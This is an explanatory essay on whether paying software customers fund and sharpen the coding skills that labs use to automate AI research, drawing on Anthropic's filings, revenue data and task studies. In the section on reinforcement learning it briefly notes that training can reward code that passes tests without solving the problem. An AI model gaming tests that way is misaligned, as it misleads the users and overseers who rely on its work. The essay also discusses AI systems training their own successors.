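# Do AI labs' paying software customers fund and sharpen the same skills that automate AI research?

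## The argument and the background it needs

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell tools that write software, and they use the same tools to build their next models. According to one argument, a lab's income and its rate of progress could rise together even if most of the economy made little use of AI, because developers pay well for these tools and the tools also speed up AI research.

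An AI lab might sell a bank a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. One of the bank's developers asks the agent to move an old payments program to a new database, and the bank pays the lab for the work. The same week, a researcher at the lab asks the same agent to change the program that trains the lab's models, start two small trial runs and chart the results. The lab earns money from the first job and saves time on the second, even if the bank's tellers, loan officers and lawyers never use AI. Some of Anthropic's staff already work roughly this way. When Boris Cherny, who created and heads the company's coding agent, Claude Code, spoke to the technology newsletter Platformer, he had not written a line of code himself for more than six months.

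### Training, inference and the coding agent

A language model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. In the first stage the lab runs enormous amounts of text and code through the model. The model predicts each next fragment of text (a token, often a word or part of one), and an algorithm nudges the numbers to make the error smaller. In a later stage the model attempts whole tasks, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. Software suits this later stage well, because a computer can run the code and check the result. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of fast, checkable feedback, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

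Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. It happens each time the bank's developer or the lab's own researcher gives the agent a job. Training, experiments and inference all use the lab's stock of specialised chips. A chip cannot run an experiment while it is serving the bank, so the argument needs a premise about computing power as well as one about money.

An early chatbot could write a short piece of code, which the user copied into an editor, ran, and brought back if it failed. A coding agent does these steps itself. It reads the request and the relevant files, drafts a plan, edits the files, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. Then it submits the change for a person to approve. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert described two variants in *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress* (Interconnects, September 2025).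 Agents in a developer's command line propose a plan and let the user interrupt, while the web version of OpenAI's Codex works alone until it has a change to propose.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in Claude Code sessions, users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. That division can work indefinitely for a bank, but it is a serious limit for a lab that hopes to automate research, because choosing what to try is a large part of a researcher's job.

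### How customers pay and how labs report it

Customers pay in two main ways. A subscription costs a fixed sum each month and gives one person access up to some limit. The other way is to pay by usage. Under Anthropic's terms, as described by the investor page Inter Capital, a company pays for each token the model reads or writes, with no minimum commitment. An agent that spends an hour reading files and retrying failed tests uses far more tokens than a person asking a chatbot a question, so usage revenue rises with the amount of work customers hand over. Anthropic calls its approach "pay-for-intelligence" and expects usage to remain the substantial majority of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Usage revenue can grow very fast without many new customers, but it can also stall fast because few customers have promised to keep spending.

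Because of that volatility, it matters which kind of revenue figure a lab is quoting. Booked revenue is what a company earned over a stated period. A run rate takes recent revenue, often from a single month, and scales it up to a year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic put its run rate above $47 billion in May 2026, but cautions that the measure lies outside standard US accounting rules and that companies define it differently. Anthropic's booked revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The two figures are compatible because the nine-month total includes months with much lower revenue than the spring pace.

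### What AI research consists of

AI research is the work of making better models. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if its training text had fewer near-duplicates. She has to find the duplicates in a huge collection of text, which is data work, and write a program to remove them, which is ordinary software engineering. She then trains two small models, one on each version of the text, using a cluster of chips that other engineers keep running. She tests both models on the same problems. Finally, she has to judge whether the difference between them is real and whether it would hold in a model many times larger.

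An agent that serves the bank well could plausibly do the middle steps. The first and last depend on research taste, the ability to choose problems and experiments that turn out to matter and to judge what their results mean. In the amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that Claude increasingly runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That list is consistent with this division, since it doesn't include choosing what to study. However, Google, in a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, reports some use of AI to generate research ideas.

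A research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress is with AI help than without it, all else equal. It differs from a coding speed-up because coding is only part of research. If coding took a fifth of research time and an agent made it instantaneous, the other four-fifths would take as long as before, and the research speed-up would be only 1.25.

AI can also help design better chips, but new chips take years to manufacture and install. A lab can use a software improvement in its own research almost at once. Chan and colleagues focus on software for this reason, and so does the argument about coding customers.

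### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Software customers, meaning those who pay a lab for coding tools or for model access with which they build or maintain software, pay enough to sustain a lab.
2. The capability they buy is one that AI research also uses.
3. Using that capability speeds up AI research materially.
4. The income becomes computing power that research can use.

The argument's conclusion is that a lab's revenue and the acceleration of its own research can grow together without broad adoption, meaning deep and regular use of AI in production across most sectors.

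Each premise has a weak and a strong form, and it matters a great deal which one a critic attacks. The strong form of premise 1 is that coding is a lab's largest source of income, and the weak form is that coding brings in enough to pay the lab's bills. The conclusion needs only the weak form. The strong form wouldn't guarantee it, because coding could be the largest part of an income that doesn't cover the bills. The conclusion also needs coding income to keep growing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. If coding income covered a lab's bills this year and then stopped growing, premise 1 would hold for a while, but the conclusion would still fail.

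The strong reading of premise 2 is that coding and AI research are fundamentally the same skill, so a lab that trains its models for paying developers is also training an automated researcher. The weak reading is that the two skills only overlap, because research includes a lot of software work and a model that gets better at the bank's software also gets better at the lab's. An overlap is enough for the argument if it lasts, but it might not. Customers could come to want cheap agents that know banking rules while researchers need agents that design experiments, and a lab would then have to choose which to train for.

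Premise 3 could mean that agents fully automate research or that they help the people who do it. Help is enough for this argument, because its conclusion is about acceleration, not automation. But that help has to speed up AI progress as a whole, and a lab can produce far more code without that happening. Full automation matters for a more dramatic claim, that AI progress would start to drive further progress and compress years of advances into months. The growth estimates that Chan and colleagues review for that scenario assume full automation.

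For premise 4, the conclusion requires research computing to grow along with revenue after customers have taken their share of the chips. The weak form is not enough, because it says only that some coding income reaches research computing, directly or by persuading investors to put in more. The strong form, that coding income pays for most research computing, is more than the conclusion needs. MBI Deep Dives' *Frontier AI's Economic Engine*, an investors' newsletter, gives one reason to expect the required growth and one to doubt it. A lab runs its own models at cost while customers pay a marked-up price, but a chip-hour used for internal research cannot serve a paying customer.

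Some premises matter more than others. The research could still accelerate without the link to customers if premise 1 or 4 failed, because investors or a rich parent company might pay for it. If premise 2 or 3 failed, coding would just be a good business.

The conclusion is only that revenue and research can grow together, not that they will, and broad adoption could still add much more money. The bank in the example does not count as broad adoption. Its developers use AI every day, but if its other departments do not, and most industries look the same, then one tool has spread widely through one occupation.

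### Why the answer matters

If further AI progress depended on spending by hospitals, factories, courts and shops, their pace of adoption would limit how fast AI improves. Legislators, schools and insurers would see each generation of systems at work before the next one arrived. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect this kind of gradual spread. But if a narrow group of customers can fund that progress, cautious adoption elsewhere won't slow the labs down, and institutions may face much more capable systems before they are used to the present ones.

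Chan and colleagues explain why lost time would hurt more in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so both could move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out. The same paper allows that AI could become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

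Research automation is also harder for outsiders to see than AI's spread through an economy, which shows up in surveys and company accounts. Labs use their newest systems internally first, so research automation could advance a long way before anyone outside noticed.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made forecasts on both sides of this divide. In an earlier interview, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (Conversations with Tyler), he expected far less economic growth from AI than the boldest optimists do, because the physical world is hard to change with digital technology. In May 2026 he thought it more likely than not that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He may have since revised the first forecast, but anyone who holds both must believe that AI research can advance much faster than the wider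 economy.

### Who has made the argument

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made most of the argument in one podcast answer, which MBI Deep Dives quotes at length. He gave two reasons for the company's focus on coding. First, it would let Anthropic "assist ourselves in AI research faster" (premises 2 and 3). Second, coding was the nearest tractable field with a large economic impact, and Anthropic needed an economic return to be viable as a research programme (premise 1). His answer is good evidence of what Anthropic intended, but it doesn't show whether the plan works.

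Lambert approached premise 2 from a user's perspective. He called coding arguably the last tractable, general field in which most people could still notice frontier models improving, and he expected coding agents to become general ones. He also mentioned using commercial agents to write small scripts and tools for his job training models.

MBI Deep Dives reports that OpenAI suggested in a memo that Anthropic's heavy reliance on coding might limit it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubted this because he expects many AI products to apply coding to business problems without the user knowing. That would make the market for coding larger, but it would also make the conclusion less clear, because coding revenue would start to include broad adoption, such as an insurance claims handler using an agent that writes programs in the background.

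The labs meanwhile wrote more openly about AI that builds AI, which they call recursive self-improvement. OpenAI described it in a December 2025 post as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the company's history into stages, from chatbots to coding agents to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, still undated, is "closing the loop", in which agents build and train models themselves.

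That same month, the journalist Mark Sullivan connected the commercial and research halves of the argument in Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding*. He wrote that coding tools bring in revenue at once and make the labs more attractive to investors, while also advancing a deeper bet on self-improving systems. He attributed this belief to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, but quoted no one from the three companies about it. He did not go on to conclude that the rest of the market can come later if the two halves support each other.

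In September 2026 Chan and colleagues, including Clark and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, argued that AI research may well be automated before most other work. They reasoned that the research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, that automating it would bring a large competitive advantage, and that the labs know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

Anthropic then made the feedback loop part of its case to investors. It said in the filing for its share sale, as quoted by Business Standard, that "the compute we devote to internal usage compounds these gains", which ties premise 4 to premise 3. It also credited the loop with advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). These claims call for some caution because Anthropic acknowledged that no third party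 had independently verified several of its operating metrics, and because it sells the product that it credits with speeding up its engineers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) nevertheless took closing the loop to be the core of the business plan, and he read the company as claiming that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. The plan had achieved less outside coding. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reported that Anthropic and its competitors were still looking for ways into a much bigger market.

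## How much software customers pay

A lab's software revenue depends on which sales are counted. The narrowest measure covers the coding products that a lab sells under its own name, such as Claude Code at Anthropic and Codex at OpenAI. A wider measure adds the model access that other companies buy and resell inside their own coding tools, such as the code editor Cursor. The widest includes every paid use of the lab's models to write or maintain software, such as when a bank's engineers connect an in-house tool to Claude. Public figures exist for the narrowest measure but are patchy for the other two.

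### Claude Code's share of Anthropic's income

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and opened it to everyone that May. By October, Claude Code's annualized revenue was nearly $1 billion and the whole company's was approaching $7 billion, according to a Reuters report relayed by Inc. Russia (2025), so Claude Code accounted for about 14% of the total. In December, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025).

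When Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it put Claude Code's run rate at over $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. That was about 18% of the company's total run rate of about $14 billion, and the share was rising. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst profile, puts the total at $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the company added about $5 billion in a few weeks, and at least a quarter of that came from Claude Code. Weekly users of Claude Code doubled over the same period, so most of its growth came from more people using it, not from each person spending more.

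The 18% is best treated as a minimum for software's share of Anthropic's income at that date. It leaves out what Cursor and similar companies paid for Claude, what software firms paid to build their own coding agents on Anthropic's platform, and any code that people wrote in the ordinary chat application. It also includes a small amount of non-software revenue, because some customers use Claude Code to produce documents and analysis. The 18% would be an overestimate only if that amount exceeded all the missing coding revenue, which seems unlikely.

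Some of the rise from 14% to 18% may reflect a change of sales channel. The Information reported that many companies moved to Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, often from Cursor or Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. If a firm switched from using Claude through Cursor to using Claude Code, all its Claude Code spending would count as new revenue on the narrow measure, even though Anthropic had already been earning part of that money through Cursor. The gain would be smaller on the wider measure, which includes resale.

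Resale revenue can also shrink when a reseller uses its own models. Cursor built one of its models, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, and it doesn't need to buy from Anthropic for the requests it handles with Composer. No single customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Cursor's share was at most 10%.

Claude Code's share of Anthropic's run rate is harder to follow after February. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) named Claude Code as one of the main contributors to Anthropic's growth, after the company's run rate had more than tripled in four months. In November, The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) singled it out again and gave a total run rate of $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion in a month. Claude Code would have needed a run rate of about $14.5 billion by then to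 keep its 18% share.

Comparing an old product figure with a newer company total can understate the product's share. In mid-2026 PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, was still using a February figure of $2.5 billion for Claude Code beside a May total of $47 billion for Anthropic. Together they give a share of 5%, which would suggest that coding's importance had collapsed. But Claude Code had been doubling in weeks, so the 5% would be right only if it had stopped growing after February, while the press was crediting it with Anthropic's growth.

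### What Anthropic's filing discloses

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must publish before selling shares to the US public. The accounts in that filing ran only to the end of June. An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter, and Rijo (2026) compared the two versions in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

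Anthropic began selling Claude in early 2023, and its revenue that year was $41 million, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that revenue rose 1,089% in 2025 to $4.59 billion, which implies about $386 million in 2024. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times the total for 2025.

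The filing divides revenue into usage fees and fixed subscriptions. The figures below for 2025 and the first half of 2026 come from *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, and those for the nine months come from Sacra.

| Period | Total revenue | Usage fees | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $3.80 billion (83%) | $0.79 billion (17%) |
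| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $13.06 billion (80%) | $3.22 billion (20%) |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.24 billion | $26.3 billion (79%) | $6.9 billion (21%) |

This breakdown doesn't list coding revenue separately. It divides customers by how they pay, and Claude Code revenue falls under both categories because some developers pay a fixed monthly fee and others pay by the token. The usage share can't be used as a measure of coding revenue either, because it includes fees for other work, such as a retailer's customer-service bot answering questions about late parcels.

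Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts the share of revenue that comes from enterprises at about 80%. That is close to the share that comes from usage fees, but the two measure different things. An insurer's fixed-price subscriptions for its claims staff, for example, count as enterprise revenue but not as usage fees, and they have nothing to do with coding.

Anthropic's definition of run rate makes the same division between usage fees and subscriptions. According to National Law Review (2026), the company multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. The accounts show third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, which is broadly in line with the run rate of about $71 billion at the end of that quarter.

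### How concentrated the customers are

A small number of organisations pay most of the money. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 30, 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million, and around 250 spent over $10 million. Sacra estimates that the customers above $100,000 spent $26.1 billion in total, an average of about $2.2 million each and 74% of all customer spending. Roughly 40 million smaller customers paid the rest.

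The number of Anthropic customers spending $1 million a year has risen quickly. It was more than 500 in February 2026, up from a dozen two years earlier, and more than 1,000 by April. Anthropic annualised spending for those counts, so a customer that spent $90,000 in one month would qualify. The September count of 1,900 included only customers that had actually spent $1 million over twelve months, which is harder for recent customers to meet. Comparing the April and September counts therefore probably understates the growth between them.

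The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average. Their share was falling. Sacra reports that all other customers generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the top five and implies a share of about 29% in the first half. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026), the filing warns that the business would suffer if one or more major customers cut their spending sharply and others did not make up the difference.

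At the end of September, Anthropic had only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, a little over two months' revenue at its run rate then. But Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier had chosen to spend roughly nine times as much. The measure excludes individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, whose fixed fees cannot grow in the same way.

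The filing also shows that some coders spend far more than other office workers. In the third quarter of 2026, people on Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month.

That comparison is between an average and an extreme, so it does not show what a typical developer pays. 华尔街见闻's summary misses this and applies the multiple of 20 to Claude Code users generally. The figure is still good evidence that a lab can earn a lot from a small group, which is the kind of customer base premise 1 requires.

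Coding customers may also bring in revenue that isn't counted as coding revenue. Anthropic told investors that Claude has spread largely through software developers and other professionals who adopt it themselves and then press their employers to buy it. Anthropic sees developers' trust as the basis for wider use within a company. If a bank's loan officers get Claude because the bank's programmers recommended it, their subscriptions aren't coding revenue, but the bank might never have bought them otherwise.

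The same process could make coding a smaller part of the total. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that hides the underlying code from the user. Cowork's adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage, according to the filing quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). But faster adoption doesn't necessarily mean more revenue, and the average of under $75 a month suggests that most office users still paid little in the third quarter.

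### Usage data and surveys

Since the accounts do not report coding separately, people often turn to measures of what customers do with AI. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts interactions with Claude by type of task. Windows Central's *A new Anthropic report shows where AI is spreading fastest* reports that the September 2025 edition, which drew on millions of interactions, found that coding was the leading use and that educational and scientific tasks were growing. About 77% of the tasks that businesses sent through Anthropic's programming interface were fully automated, meaning that the customer handed over the whole job, compared with about half on the chat application.

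Coding's share of interactions probably understates its share of revenue, because a coding agent uses far more tokens per request than a chatbot. The index supports the claim that coding is the most common use of Claude, and the spending of heavy Claude Code users suggests that it is also among the most lucrative, but neither shows what percentage of revenue comes from coding.

Another popular measure counts commits, the saved changes that programmers make to a shared body of code. In February 2026 Anthropic cited an analysis which estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That share had doubled in a month. Most corporate code is private, so the count leaves it out. A hobbyist on a $20 plan can add many commits to the count while a bank that pays far more adds none.

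Surveys of business spending are more relevant, but they tend to measure a lab's share of the coding market rather than how much of its revenue comes from coding. PitchBook credits Anthropic with 54% of the enterprise coding market. Anthropic could hold that share and still earn most of its revenue elsewhere if the coding market were small compared with its other business. But PitchBook also considers Anthropic's reliance on coding a concentration risk, which makes sense only if coding brings in a large part of its revenue.

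The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which publishes some of the best-known estimates of what companies spend on AI, is an investor in Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal named it among the backers that planned to buy more shares in the November offering, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). Menlo's numbers may be right, but it is a poor sole source for the claim that Anthropic is dominant because it gains when Anthropic looks that way.

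### OpenAI's different route

OpenAI grew large on ChatGPT, its chatbot for the general public. In August 2025 OpenAI's revenue run rate was $13 billion, while Anthropic's had just passed $5 billion. OpenAI expected the growth of ChatGPT, which then had more than 800 million weekly users, to bring its run rate above $20 billion by the end of the year. It had released Codex only that spring, for the command line in April and in the cloud in May, after Claude Code had appeared. Coding was almost certainly not OpenAI's largest source of income at that point, even including developers who bought its models directly.

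OpenAI is a counterexample to the strong form of premise 1, that coding is a lab's largest source of income, if the premise is meant to apply to all frontier labs. It doesn't refute the weak form, because one company earning most of its income from chat subscriptions is little evidence about whether another could support itself through coding.

OpenAI has since moved towards Anthropic's market. Despite the doubts in its memo about relying on coding, it made Codex a stronger competitor during 2026, according to The Information. It has also emphasized Codex's desktop application more, cut prices for developers, and begun to combine Codex with ChatGPT and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks.

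Commercial pressure may explain part of this. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the corporate card company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI was also reportedly missing its internal revenue targets. Ramp's comparison doesn't measure how much those businesses spent.

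There are signs that the shift is working, but they don't include a revenue figure for Codex. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed in one week of August 2026, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter warns that tokens do not translate directly into users or spending, and a cheap model can process far more text than an expensive one while earning less. ChatGPT meanwhile passed a billion weekly users. Determining whether coding has become OpenAI's main business would require comparing Codex's revenue with revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions for the same month.

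OpenAI's move also puts pressure on Anthropic's coding income. Claude Code's customers saw their costs surge after the change to usage-based pricing, and they can now switch to Codex or to stronger open models from China. But The Information found that many enterprises were staying with Claude Code while they looked for ways to contain costs. Sacra reports that Anthropic's own price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, so the company already needs much more usage just to keep its revenue from falling.

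### Whether coding pays the bills

Anthropic's customers as a whole pay nearly enough to cover its operating costs. By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted by thezvi. It had therefore used up about $9.4 billion of investors' money, compared with roughly $21 billion of revenue since Claude went on sale. Over the first nine months of 2026, it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion. Its net loss was much larger, at $104 billion, mostly because of accounting changes in the value of its financing.

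A company that roughly breaks even would lose money without its coding customers, provided that they pay more than they cost to serve. The third-quarter figures give a way to estimate how large Anthropic's coding revenue would have to be for the company to lose money without it. Anthropic kept 15% of its revenue as operating profit that quarter, on an adjusted measure that leaves out share-based pay and charitable donations. The published accounts do not establish the cost of serving customers, but suppose it was half of all revenue. Of every $100 in revenue, $50 would then go on serving customers, $35 on research and everything else, and $15 would be left over.

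Coding customers would then have to bring in $70 of the $100, since half of their $70 would pay for serving them and the other $35 would cover the rest of the company. The required share would fall to 50% if serving customers took $70 of every $100, and rise to about 78% if it took a third. Claude Code's share was 18% in February, far below all of these. Coding revenue on the widest measure might reach the lower end of the range, but the public figures do not show that it has.

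This test is demanding because it holds Anthropic's research budget at its 2026 level. A lab with less income could spend less and still train frontier models, as Anthropic did in 2025, when its entire computing bill was $7.3 billion. If Claude Code merely kept its 18% share, it was earning about $14.5 billion a year by October 2026. If half of that went to serving customers, the other half would have roughly matched the 2025 computing bill.

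The figures therefore support the weak form of premise 1 for a lab about the size of Anthropic in 2025. They do not establish it for Anthropic at its present size, since the company now seems to need its other customers as well. The strong form may well be true of Anthropic, since observers attribute much of its growth to Claude Code, but this is unproven. The strong form was almost certainly false of OpenAI in 2025.

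## Which skills customers and AI researchers both use

Premise 2 is that software customers pay for a capability that AI research also uses. One way to test it is to list the tasks AI researchers do and check which ones a bank or a music-streaming company would also give to a coding agent.

Researchers spent much of their time on code even before agents could write much of it. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a report from the research group Epoch AI. Their accounts suggested that forming hypotheses and planning were vital but took much less time than writing and debugging the code to test those hypotheses. Coding remained a core part of the job even for senior researchers with management duties. All eight expected engineering tasks to drive the automation of research over the next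 five years.

They disagreed about how much time that would save. Owen showed them a sample task, which was to put a more efficient version of attention (the part of a language model that relates each token to the others) into an existing model, then retrain and test it. One researcher said an AI that could do this would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

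### The tasks one by one

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier lab much more finely, into more than sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). The tasks fall under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate (Envisioning, *O\*NET for AI R&D*, 2026). Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and expects to have missed some tasks.

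Anthropic sorted about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 by main activity. Customers were building something new in 25% of sessions and fixing something broken in 26%. In another 17% they were operating software, which includes deploying it, running pipelines and monitoring systems. They were planning or exploring in 14%, analyzing data or writing prose in 13%, and testing code or directing other agents in 5%.

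The table below compares eight research tasks with the most similar work that customers buy. A task counts as shared if an agent that does the commercial work well could also do most of the research task under a researcher's direction. It counts as partly shared if an important part of the research task has no common commercial counterpart. These classifications are judgements, and some could reasonably have gone the other way.

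| Research task | Nearest work that customers buy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a hypothesis | Deciding which feature to build | Not shared |
| Designing an experiment | Planning a change; comparing two versions of a web page | Partly shared |
| Writing training code | Adding to or changing an existing program | Shared |
| Optimising low-level code for chips | Speeding up a slow program or database | Partly shared |
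| Building data pipelines | Moving and cleaning business records | Shared |
| Running and debugging jobs | Deploying, monitoring and repairing software | Partly shared |
| Evaluating models | Writing and running software tests | Partly shared |
| Analysing results | Analysing business data and reporting on it | Partly shared |

The overlap is greatest in building and running things, and it has probably been growing. Between October and April, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. Researchers need agents that can run a job and interpret the output, and customers increasingly asked for the same thing. These shares count sessions, so they don't show how much customers spent on each kind of work, and they exclude agents that run without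 a person in the conversation.

Model evaluation is only partly a shared skill, because running a test and inventing one are different jobs. One benchmark gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Software customers constantly need to get other people's code to run. But when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

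An agent can also be poor at a task that customers and researchers share. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finished the company's own research tasks without help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% at launching them, but only 25% at writing code for inference and serving, the software that handles users' requests. Agents therefore did worse at serving code, which sounds like work a software company would buy, than at monitoring training runs, which sounds more specialised. The reason may be that serving code belongs to a large system in which small mistakes have serious consequences. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's rates for broader categories as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

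Anthropic has applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, doing large parts under close direction, but it did none of the work fully autonomously. Customers divide work with Claude Code in a similar way.

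### How a gain on one side reaches the other

The most direct link is that customers and AI researchers can use the same model. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are the same whether a bank or a researcher sends the request, so training that makes the model better at finding bugs helps both. But labs can also make separate versions for separate uses. OpenAI adapted GPT-5 into GPT-5-Codex for its coding agent. Interconnects reports that the new version scored only slightly higher on tests but behaved quite differently, answering small requests quickly and working for hours on large ones. A researcher who kept using the general model would not have benefited from that improvement.

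Customers and researchers can also both benefit from better agent software, which opens files and runs commands for the model. Lambert tried the same Claude model in Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot and found wide gaps in how well it worked. He attributed Claude Code's advantage to Anthropic's long in-house experience of getting the most out of models. If a lab learns to stop its agent losing track of a long file, for example, both groups can benefit without any change to the model's weights.

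Then there is reinforcement learning, the later of the two training stages. A common version for code goes like this:

1. The lab collects tasks that a computer can check. One task might be a program with a bug, plus a set of tests that a correct repair would pass.
2. The model attempts the task several times, say eight, each in its own copy of the program. Its choices involve some chance, so the attempts differ.
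3. A computer runs the tests on each result and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
4. The algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25.
5. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely, in proportion to those scores.
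6. The lab repeats this over a great many tasks.

In symbols, the weights θ move in the direction of Σ (r − r̄) ∇ log p(attempt). Here r is an attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, p is the probability the model gave that attempt, and ∇ log p is the direction of change in the weights that would raise p fastest. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, r − r̄ is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the task. The lab therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

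The test result does not show which steps led to success, so the algorithm reinforces everything in a successful attempt. It can reinforce good habits, such as reading an error message before changing any code. These habits are as useful in a training script as in a payments program, which is the main reason to expect practice on commercial software to help with research software. The algorithm can also reinforce bad habits, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

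The method also works directly on research tasks that have a quick and reliable score. Newsroom America notes that it is much harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. A lab might wait months to learn whether a direction was good, and would then have only one result, which could be due to luck.

Paying users also supply feedback. Cherny told Bloomberg that a customer's complaint about Claude Code could lead to a fix within minutes. A lab's terms determine whether it may train on customers' work. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms to allow training on chats and coding sessions from people on its free, Pro and Max plans unless they opted out. The change did not apply to organisations on its commercial terms, including those that pay by the token. Under those terms, the bank's payments code would not become training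 data just because the bank used Claude on it.

A lab can still learn from such customers indirectly. It can see what kinds of work they buy, hear where the agent fails, and write its own practice tasks to match. When Anthropic sorted Claude Code sessions, it used a privacy-preserving method and recorded what the sessions were for and how they ended.

### Claude Code's route out of the lab

Claude Code is the clearest case of a tool passing from a lab to its customers. Cherny began it as a side project in an experimental division of Anthropic that he compares to Bell Labs, AT&T's old research arm. Ghaffary reports in *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut* that engineers across the company used it for months before its release. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Cherny whether he was forcing people to use it, Cherny said he had only given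 them access.

The same tool later suited companies with quite different products. About two-thirds of the staff at Spotify, the music-streaming company, chose to use Claude Code, and its chief architect said that no similar product had spread as fast there. Claude Code's popularity among Anthropic's engineers doesn't show that it was good at research experiments, because those engineers also do plenty of ordinary software work.

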